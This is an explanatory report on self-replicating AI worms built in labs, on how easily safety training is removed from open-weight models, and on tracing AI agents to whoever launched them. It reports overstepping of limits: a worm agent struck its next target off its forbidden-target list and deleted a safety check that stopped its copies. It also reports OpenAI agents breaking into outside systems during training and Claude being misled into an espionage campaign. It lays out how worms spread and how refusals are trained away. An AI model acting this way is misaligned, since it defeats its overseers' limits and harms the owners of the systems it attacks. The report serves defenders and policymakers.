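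Sceptics focus on this last group of limits. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other controls that could change the outcome dramatically. O'Reilly added that such a worm has to move large model files, which security teams could notice. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, said in The Star that AI systems are clumsy and "do weird stuff", which can set off security defences.

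Guan and colleagues reply that they designed the network to test whether the worm could work out how to break into different kinds of machines, and that the limits reflect how early this prototype is rather than whether such worms are feasible. They deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. They expect better models to remove many of the failures.

This is good evidence that such a worm can exist, but weaker evidence about how far one would get, which is what O'Reilly and Lahav are asking. On a network where only one machine in fifty has a usable weakness, the worm would spend most of its time attacking machines it cannot enter. It made up for its low success rate by trying repeatedly, and monitoring software looks for repeated failed attacks. The objection about large files has less force, because in this design only the machines with GPUs need the weights.

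### No account to close and no single server to seize

The Toronto worm is designed to run an open-weight model on its victims' machines, so the model's developer cannot stop it by closing an account. Guan and colleagues point out that no single company controls the model, the hardware or the harness, so a regulator also has no obvious party to give orders to.

Seizing one server may not stop the worm either, because other captured machines are supposed to take over its work. The main runs did not test this. In those runs, every request from a copy travelled back through the chain of machines to the first attacking machine, and from there to the shared pool, so disconnecting that first machine would have left every copy without a model. Even in the full design, the worm depends on the GPU machines it has captured. In this network there were at most five, and clearing them all would disable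 the other copies unless those copies could reach a model elsewhere.

An accident in one run suggests how hard clean-up could be. The researchers had mistakenly included a file of the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, passed them to its other copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop all the copies by hand, but they missed one, and it spread through the network again using the same passwords. Guan and colleagues excluded this run from their results.

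The agent could also remove the prototype's own safety limits. The code included a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and the agent sometimes removed its next target from the list. On several other occasions, after a faulty safety check had stopped a new copy from starting, the agent that had made the copy deleted the check and tried again. Nobody had told it to do either. The worm stayed in the laboratory because the researchers had placed the essential limits outside the virtual machines, on the host computers, which the agent could not access. They recommend this as a general rule for experiments with agents that can modify themselves. A limit that the agent can reach should count as removable even when no person intends to remove it.

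### Defences that still interrupt the spread

Defenders can leave some machines vulnerable and still end an outbreak, as long as they keep the reproduction number below 1. Papernot's statement to *The New York Times*, in an article republished by The Star, that "you have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this" is therefore too strong. The team is more hopeful on its laboratory's website, where Guan and colleagues write that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot freely reach each other, would substantially limit the worm.

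The Hacker News recommends starting with machines that have GPUs, since one captured GPU machine on an undivided network could do the reasoning for every infected device around it. The worm's copies shared every password they found, and several of the test hosts were open to attack only through a password taken from another machine. Using a different password for each machine and requiring a second proof of identity at login would close those routes. Fast patching no longer stops the worm everywhere at once, but each patch still leaves it with fewer ways in.

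Monitoring should work well against this prototype because it does not conceal its activity. It connects over unusual channels and reuses stolen passwords in a regular pattern. A criminal version could be much harder to detect, so these signs are a poor basis for long-term defence. A language model running on a machine with no legitimate need for one would be harder to disguise, although Guan and colleagues warn that a worm with full control of the machine could try to hide it.

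The worm spreads slowly enough to give defenders some time, but perhaps not enough. It took five days to reach half the network, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The experiment included none of these defences, so nobody has measured how much any of them would slow the worm.

AI may also help defenders find their weaknesses before attackers do. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, says in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) that the attacking and defending uses of AI are "mirrors of each other". Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses. But after finding a weakness, a defender still has to test a fix and install it without breaking anything. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most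 organisations already know of more weaknesses than they can deal with.

### Whether to publish

Security researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes this practice, known as responsible disclosure, and two ways to extend it to other research. Researchers could wait until a countermeasure is ready, or publish their results without the details most useful to an attacker.

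No software maker could have solved the problem with a patch, so Guan and colleagues informed several Canadian government bodies and took advice from the authorities and their university on how to release the work. They withheld the code, the name of the model and parts of the agent's design. The university was setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code for defensive work, and the team promised to release the test network to everyone.

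Their main argument for publishing is that criminals and governments are probably working on similar worms already, so withholding the research would mostly keep defenders uninformed. They also wanted to correct an assumption in the policy debate, which had focused on the most powerful closed models and treated small open-weight ones as too weak to be a serious threat. If that assumption is wrong, rules that cover only the largest models miss part of the danger, and policymakers would be unlikely to learn this without published evidence.

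The case against publishing this result starts from the fact that nobody can patch a language model's general ability to write attacks. Publishing an ordinary software flaw tends to help defenders because they can patch it, and the attack then stops working. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper, similarly suggests that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. Withholding the code does not fully answer this objection, because the most useful thing an attacker could learn may be that a small, free model is good enough. Some protection remains because building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

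Outsiders can check the paper's arithmetic and reasoning, but they cannot repeat the experiment because the model and code are secret. Until the vetted access works, they have to take the success rates on trust. The paper was also still under peer review when it came out.

On balance, the decision to publish looks right. Air and colleagues had already published a closely related result in May, so withholding this one would have gained little time. The defences that would help most are familiar, but large organisations take months or years to put them in place, so an early warning is useful even without a new countermeasure. Deciding how widely to share the code is harder. Defenders need a working worm to find out which defences stop it, but every additional copy of the code increases the risk of theft.

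## Small models on cheap home devices, October 2026

The agents built in Toronto and at Palisade relied on data-centre graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published experiments on whether a self-replicating agent could do without them. They focused on household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, and concluded that small open-weight models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. They based this conclusion on separate experiments, each testing a different part of the process.

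### What each experiment tested

The researchers bought 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, to test whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. They chose a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, which was too large for the 4 gigabytes of memory in a single box (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). They split the model so that each box ran a small piece of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 1,000 words an hour.

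That is very slow for an agent. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to take over one new device, the 15 boxes would need about three days to produce them, plus the time to read the results of each step. The boxes shared one local network, but few homes contain 15 of them. Boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet, which would probably slow the model further. They would also go offline at different times. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all 15 would be online at once only 46% of the time.

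In the TV-box test the researchers did the installation themselves. In a separate test of whether a small model could do that work, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, these ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a computer with a high-end gaming graphics card. Qwen installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself. The result still matters because several of Palisade's agents had failed at installation after breaking in. This agent could read the error messages and try something else, whereas an ordinary worm's programmer has to prepare it in advance for each kind of machine.

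Another experiment tested whether a worm could spread from one device to the next. The researchers set up a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each running software that emulates an Android device. They put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, as 华尔街见闻 reports, seven in the remaining one. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence.

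| Test | Machines | Who installed the model | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap hardware | 15 Android TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | 9 types of computer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
| Spread | 8 emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

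### Why the spread result is an upper bound

The emulated devices had an open entry point that required no login. The chance that a worm copies itself to a device is

P(copy) = P(access) × P(set-up, given access),

and this test made the first factor close to 1. Suppose that a worm can set itself up on 90% of the devices it gets into, but can get into only one in twenty of those it finds. It would then succeed on 4.5% of them. Zhou and Freeman accordingly call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. Some cheap boxes do leave the factory with access this open, but a home router usually stands between them and the internet.

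There were also few trials. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four out of five, and if its chance of success was the same each time, that chance could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, at 95% confidence. The machines all imitated the same kind of device, so an installation that worked on one was likely to work on the next. Household devices vary much more, which the test on nine types of hardware took into account.

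GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the emulated devices, so it directed the worm from a separate server and never copied its own weights. It installed Llama on each device, but Llama did not plan how to reach the next one. Disconnecting GLM-5.2's server would therefore have stopped the worm from spreading. The main runs of the Toronto worm had the same weakness.

A full demonstration would require a small model to get into a real household device, install its own weights there or across several such devices, and direct the next hop from there. No experiment combined these steps. The TV boxes were real household devices, but people set them up. Qwen installed itself, but on machines it could already use. The worm spread, but a large model ran it from elsewhere. These results can't simply be combined, because nobody knows whether a model as small as Qwen, running as slowly as the TV boxes did,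 could complete every step before something interrupted it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers' concession, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Air and colleagues had come closer to combining the parts of this process in May, when a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself along a chain of rented servers, though on much better hardware. A model about the size that concerns Zhou and Freeman can therefore already complete the process on machines that people have prepared for it. It is still unclear whether it can do so on the weak and varied hardware found in homes.

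### Notes passed to later copies

Small models did better when earlier agents left them notes. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B through six generations of the installation task. Each new agent started afresh but received its predecessors' notes, including which errors they had met and what they had tried. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Later ones succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, according to 华尔街见闻, so the widely quoted 84% is the best result rather than a typical one.

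The improvement matters most over several hops. With one attempt at each, an agent that succeeds 45% of the time would complete four installations in a row about 4% of the time. At 61% the figure is 14%, and at 84% it is 50%. This assumes the notes remain equally useful on every new device, which is doubtful if the next one is a different kind.

Hintze's point that identical copies of a weights file cannot evolve also needs qualifying, because these agents inherited experience through text notes while their weights stayed the same. A population could improve this way without anyone retraining the model, but only as far as the model can understand and use the notes.

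The researchers also let Qwen consult a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, but success did not improve because the small model could not formulate useful questions. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that an attacker could not easily make up for a weak model by giving it access to a strong one. But the result covers only one small model and one way of asking for help.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

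Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the rate that small, freely available models have in the past. They call the date a rough estimate. They suggest, more tentatively, that small replicators carrying their own weights may become possible soon afterwards.

The trend in general ability may not predict the exact date well, because an agent must complete many steps without a fatal mistake to replicate. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of twenty steps finishes them all 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A modest improvement could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a small shortfall could delay this by months. A better harness might bring the date forward without a new model, as the experiment with notes suggests. Developers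 could push it back by publishing fewer small models.

The forecast is weaker on hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters may match GLM-5.2 in ability but still need several TV boxes working together to run. The models that fit easily on one very cheap device are far less capable. Saxton used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to control the lights at home, running it on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was allowed to control three listed devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal test of an older model, but a model that makes such mistakes would probably struggle to set up software on an unfamiliar machine.

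As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result in which a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the eight-device test, though the forecast had almost four weeks left. Repeating the test with newer small models would settle the question fairly cheaply. A success would only match GLM-5.2 on devices that require no login, and the worm would still need a server until the small model could run on the devices themselves.

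### Kurtzer's objections and the researchers' concessions

In a post on X, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, denied that the experiments had demonstrated self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected on three grounds: the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and they had left access to the target machines open. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that its results still fell short of the headline.

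Kurtzer is right that this was not hacking, because the agent used access that had been left open. Kurtzer is also right that, strictly speaking, GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself, because it installed a different model and stayed on its own server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers had stated both limits in their post, along with the uncertainty about timing. The dispute is therefore more about whether the results justify a warning that the danger may be months away than about what happened in the experiments.

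The objection about agency is weaker. The agent was told to spread, so the study doesn't show whether a model would do so unprompted. But a criminal who releases a worm will also tell it to spread. For that threat, it matters whether the agent can work out the steps once instructed, and GLM-5.2 did so in the eight-device test.

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised objections similar to Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more favourable, treating the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026) takes a middle position, saying that the experiment revealed significant challenges in building such a replicator but that the results still give reason for concern about new kinds of worm.

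The critics have the stronger argument about the study's title, which suggests that models may already be capable of this. But the case for the warning is still strong, because other researchers have separately shown most of the missing parts. Luo and colleagues had agents break into servers through real software flaws, and Air and colleagues had a small model copy its own weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with the developers of open-weight ones, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

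### BADBOX 2.0 and the supply of insecure devices

Ordinary malware has already infected very large numbers of household devices. BADBOX 2.0 is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. It consists largely of cheap Android TV boxes, tablets and projectors. The security company HUMAN reported in March 2025 that the botnet had infected more than one million devices. Google put the number at more than ten million when it sued the alleged operators in July 2025. The figures come from different dates and investigators, so they don't show that the botnet grew tenfold in four months.

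The FBI warned in June 2025 that the criminals behind BADBOX 2.0 had either put malicious software on home devices before sale or infected them during set-up, through apps the buyer had to download. The operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to the owners' home internet connections, so that other criminals' traffic appeared to come from an ordinary household.

BADBOX 2.0 is good evidence that millions of insecure devices are in people's homes and that their owners rarely notice an infection. It doesn't show much about how fast a worm would spread, because most of the devices did not get the malware from one another. One defence of the status quo is that the open access in the eight-device test was artificial. BADBOX 2.0 weakens that defence, because the operators of a large botnet already have access to the devices they control and wouldn't need an AI agent to break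 in.

Zhou and Freeman used another botnet, Kimwolf, to estimate scale. At its peak it had infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the calculation, two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of a model at once. At the speed of the TV-box test, those copies would together produce some 52,000 tokens a second. Each copy would write only 1,000 words an hour, so they would be better at many small jobs in parallel than at one long and difficult job. The estimate assumes that the agent can organise the devices into groups and that every device is as powerful as the boxes in the test, which cheap routers often would not be.

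### What slow growth means for defenders

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. If a population starts with *N*₀ copies and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

copies. With a doubling time of three days, a single copy becomes about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months. In Palisade's simulation of an outbreak on servers, where the number doubled about every 53 minutes, the same growth to a million would take less than 18 hours. Defenders would have weeks to study a slow outbreak, warn owners and persuade internet providers to act, provided that someone noticed it early.

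If nobody did, the slow pace would help much less. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day. To stop the growth and bring the reproduction number down to 1, defenders would have to remove about an additional 21% of the copies every day. With one copy per device, that is about 200 devices a day when there are 1,000 copies, and more than 400,000 a day when there are two million. A slow outbreak may also attract less attention in its first weeks than WannaCry, which shut down hospitals in an afternoon.

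An internet provider could spot a model copying itself between TV boxes by the amount of data transferred, since even a compressed model with several billion parameters takes up gigabytes. Downloads would be hard to pick out because streaming a film also uses gigabytes. Uploads of that size to strangers are more suspicious, since most people use these boxes only to watch.

Even after an alert, defenders would have trouble finding the device. A company has administrators who can disconnect a server and search its logs, but a household usually has neither administrators nor logs. All its devices also normally share one public internet address. An outside investigator who sees that address must get the customer's name from the provider, often through a court, and then needs the customer's help to find out whether the agent is running on the television box or the oven. The investigator may have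 to repeat this in a dozen countries. Each device leads back to another household that only bought a cheap gadget, much like Karen in Lin's example. Notes that the copies passed on might record some of the route, but a trail through thousands of homes could still end at a connection that someone had rented from a botnet.

Infected devices are also hard to clean. A factory reset may remove a program that arrived after purchase, but it leaves the original weakness in place, so the device can be infected again. A reset often fails against malware like BADBOX, which can be part of the built-in software that the reset restores. Many off-brand manufacturers provide no security updates, and some buyers would have to throw the device away. Security laws that ban weak default passwords, such as Britain's, cover new products but not devices already in use.

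## Open-weight models whose safety training can be removed

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the copies ran on open-weight models, whose developers could not stop them. A lasting safety limit on such a model would have to be part of the weights and survive further training by someone trying to remove it. Researchers have made some progress towards this since 2024, but nobody has built a safeguard that a determined user cannot remove.

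### Why a refusal can be untrained

A developer builds a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. In both stages, a program compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Each adjustment is called a training step. Anyone who has the weights can continue this process towards a different goal.

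The second stage usually leaves the model's abilities in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that describes its typical effect as a "wrapper" around those abilities. A model that refuses to help break into a server may still be able to do so. Removing the refusal takes little training because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

People routinely remove the safety training from open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is supposed to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with as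 few as ten training examples unrelated to the erased subject. Those examples can't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so the model must have still contained it after unlearning.

The computing cost is also low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one full run of hostile fine-tuning on a biological model at about $50. Fine-tuning a large language model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on the model.

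Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. GLM-5.2, the model that directed the worm in the eight-device test, refused none of the offensive-hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Palisade's Qwen agents did refuse in many runs, though inconsistently.

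### Safeguards that stay on the server

Account checks, monitoring and cut-offs depend on the developer's own servers and staff, so they don't come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, and honest users may well want one, but Casper and colleagues point out that it is trivial to disable.

Publishing a model's weights also prevents the developer from correcting mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not be able to do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than three million times a month.

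### The search for safeguards that last

Casper and colleagues write that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training. The realistic aim is to make this harder, so researchers measure how many training steps, or how much text, an attacker needs to restore the unwanted ability.

In 2024 much of the effort went into tamper-resistant training, which trains a model to withstand simulated tampering. One prominent method, TAR, did badly when other researchers tested it. O'Brien and colleagues report that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Attackers could consistently undo the safeguards of that period within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often within a few dozen.

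*Deep Ignorance* instead kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining text for biology that could help someone make a weapon, and the stricter version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For safety, they tested the models on related but harmless knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and no worse on other subjects. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times what the earlier safeguards had withstood.

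That is a large improvement, but the 10,000-step attacks took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, or about $170 at the protein study's price of $5 per GPU-hour. They used about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. A well-funded group could run much longer attacks than the researchers did.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering well when they were given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, added after pretraining, blocked this, but that no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters for agents because they often have internet access. The Toronto worm, for example, looked up published advisories on flaws that were newer than its model.

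Filtering may also be poorly suited to the abilities a self-replicating agent needs. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science, and that it does not build durable safeguards for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The knowledge needed to copy a model to a new server is even harder to filter out, because it is part of ordinary system administration.

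In late 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear after little training. After 293 training steps, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the material it had trained on, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. It still scored lower on questions held back from training, 54% against 60%, though three runs are too few to be sure of that gap. The paper at one point calls the original resistance an artefact, but its conclusion that a model without dangerous information will not necessarily be slow to learn it is more careful and better supported.

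*DETER* (2026) describes a way to strengthen filtering, tested with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi periodically showed the model some of the filtered-out medical documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model with about one billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest. If that trend continued, the method could be valuable for models of the size people use, but nobody has tested it on one. The attacker still succeeded every time, using text equal to 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

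The 2.09 million tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* come from studies that measured different things, so the gap between them does not show that the newer method is far weaker. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once their model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs on factual questions. A model may pick up the style of medical papers well before it learns their contents. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, argues that studies in this field differ so much in their attacks and measures that developers cannot tell which defences are promising.

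### How far open-weight models lag behind

Since the safeguards do not last, much depends on what the models can do. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers usually express the difference as time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes similar comparisons, including one for cybersecurity alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly, on short tasks and on long simulated attacks, and reported its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

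| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
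| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months |

The best open-weight model is therefore about three to four months behind in general ability and four to seven in cybersecurity, with Epoch AI's more recent estimate at the upper end. Both ranges are uncertain. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the model's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from models that are better at well-known tests than at real work.

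The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model shows a new ability to find software flaws, people with access to it can find and fix those flaws in their own systems before an open-weight model can find them without safeguards. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of the time to prepare for that jump had passed by October, when, according to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165.

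Even seven months is a short time for this kind of work, because many organisations install patches slowly, as WannaCry showed. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A delay of any length does not help the owners of cheap TV boxes that never receive updates.

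Defenders appear to be using the time they have. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that strained security teams. Lambert thinks this "seems like the system working", since more people are finding and patching flaws, but expects the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off.

### The case for open release and the case for limits

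Supporters of open release care most about who controls the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released all of it. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," writes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. A customer of a closed model depends on a company that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. Mozilla compares this dependence to the early web, when one company tried to control access to it.

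Competition and cost are also factors. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Krikorian said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Open weights also allow research that closed models do not. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Much of the evidence on self-replication exists because Palisade and the Fudan and Toronto groups could run the models themselves.

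The defensive argument for open-weight models is that a hospital or a ministry can run one on its own computers to check its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. It can also afford to do so often, though attackers benefit from the same low prices. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

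People who want limits on open release point out that a company that misjudges a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, AISI writes, these options "are lost permanently". Open-weight models are also already being used to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Supporters of limits mostly accept the benefits of openness for ordinary models. They worry about the few that could seriously help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and they do not think that cheap access for everyone else justifies giving those models to anonymous users.

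The two sides disagree most sharply about whether limits would work. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave Kimi and GLM available to attackers while depriving defenders of American alternatives. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Supporters of limits can point out that very few companies can train such models, so an agreement among a handful of them would cover most of the danger. But Chinese developers would have to join, and they have a commercial reason not to. The agreement would also have to come soon. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was still six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities.

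*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It treats open release as a contribution to research and asks developers to build in safeguards that survive changes to the model, though it acknowledges that these are still at an early stage. Until they improve, staged release looks like the better option. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer can offer limited access first, watch for unexpected uses, and only then publish the weights. This delays the benefits of openness by weeks or months but otherwise preserves them, and it gives the developer a last chance to decide against publication.

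### What removal does to attribution

When someone misuses a closed model, the company that runs it has records of the user's account, payment and requests. Investigators can start from these records even if the name on the account is false. An open-weight model can run on a private or stolen machine without creating any of these records.

Suppose a company in Beijing publishes a model that refuses to attack computers. A hobbyist in Brazil trains the refusals out and uploads the result under a false name. A third person downloads it, connects it to a harness and releases it from a server rented with a stolen card. Investigators who recover a copy might identify the original model within a day. But the company doesn't know who uses its model, and the hobbyist has never had contact with the attacker. The website that hosted the altered version may have a record of the upload, and perhaps of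 the attacker's download, if the attacker didn't get the file from somebody else.

Removing a model's safety training also makes it harder to assign responsibility for an attack. The company can argue that its model was safe when released, the hobbyist who removed the training can say they attacked nobody, and the attacker can say they altered nothing. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that open-weight models often pass through many hands and several countries, which makes it harder to decide who should answer for the harm. Investigators also can't assume that someone tampered with a model just because it never refuses a request. SaferAI tested the version of GLM-5.2 that its developer had published, and the model refused nothing.

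## Tracing AI agents to whoever launched them

Two groups of incidents show how much the records of a company that runs a closed model can help investigators trace an agent. In 2025, people used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on companies and governments. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into outside systems during training and testing, although nobody had told them to.

### An espionage campaign that people directed

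In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. In the ten days after detecting the group, it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

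People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It based this on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which at times arrived several times a second, faster than a person could work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

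Anthropic could see this much because Claude ran on its servers. Its investigators knew that the operators had persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms, and that Claude had made some things up, including passwords that did not work. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. It has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams, and it would have no record of what those teams did unless they also used Claude.

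Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Its full report presents this as fact, without giving a confidence level or supporting evidence. The company names no victims or suspects and lists no network addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could compare with their own records. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so investigators would have learned little from the tools about who was using them.

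Anthropic had good evidence for the first of Lin's three layers of attribution, the accounts that did the work. It did not identify the people using those accounts, and readers have to trust its conclusion about the state behind them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the victims, but an outsider still can't tell how strong the case against China is.

### OpenAI's agents on outside systems

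OpenAI ran the agents involved in the 2026 incidents on its own computers, with limited internet access or none. When the agents could not get what a task required, many looked for another way to get it.

| Outside system | Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | When the link to OpenAI became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | Uploaded more than 2,000 packages of code and tried to steal users' access keys | 11 September |
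| German-language wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions | 4 September |
| urlquery.net | 6 March to at least 16 September | Used the site to reach other websites and tried to break into three data providers | 23 September, for part of the activity |
| Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | Broke into its servers and took private data and code | 21 July |

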